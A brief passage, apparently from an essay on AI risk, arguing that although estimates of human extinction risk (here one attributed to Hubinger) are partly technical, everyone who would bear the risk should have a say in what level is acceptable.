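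Hubinger's estimate raises the same problem on a larger scale. Whether the chance of human extinction is 1% or 10% is partly a technical question, and his work gives him relevant evidence. But everyone who would bear the risk should have a say in how much is acceptable and who may impose it on whom.
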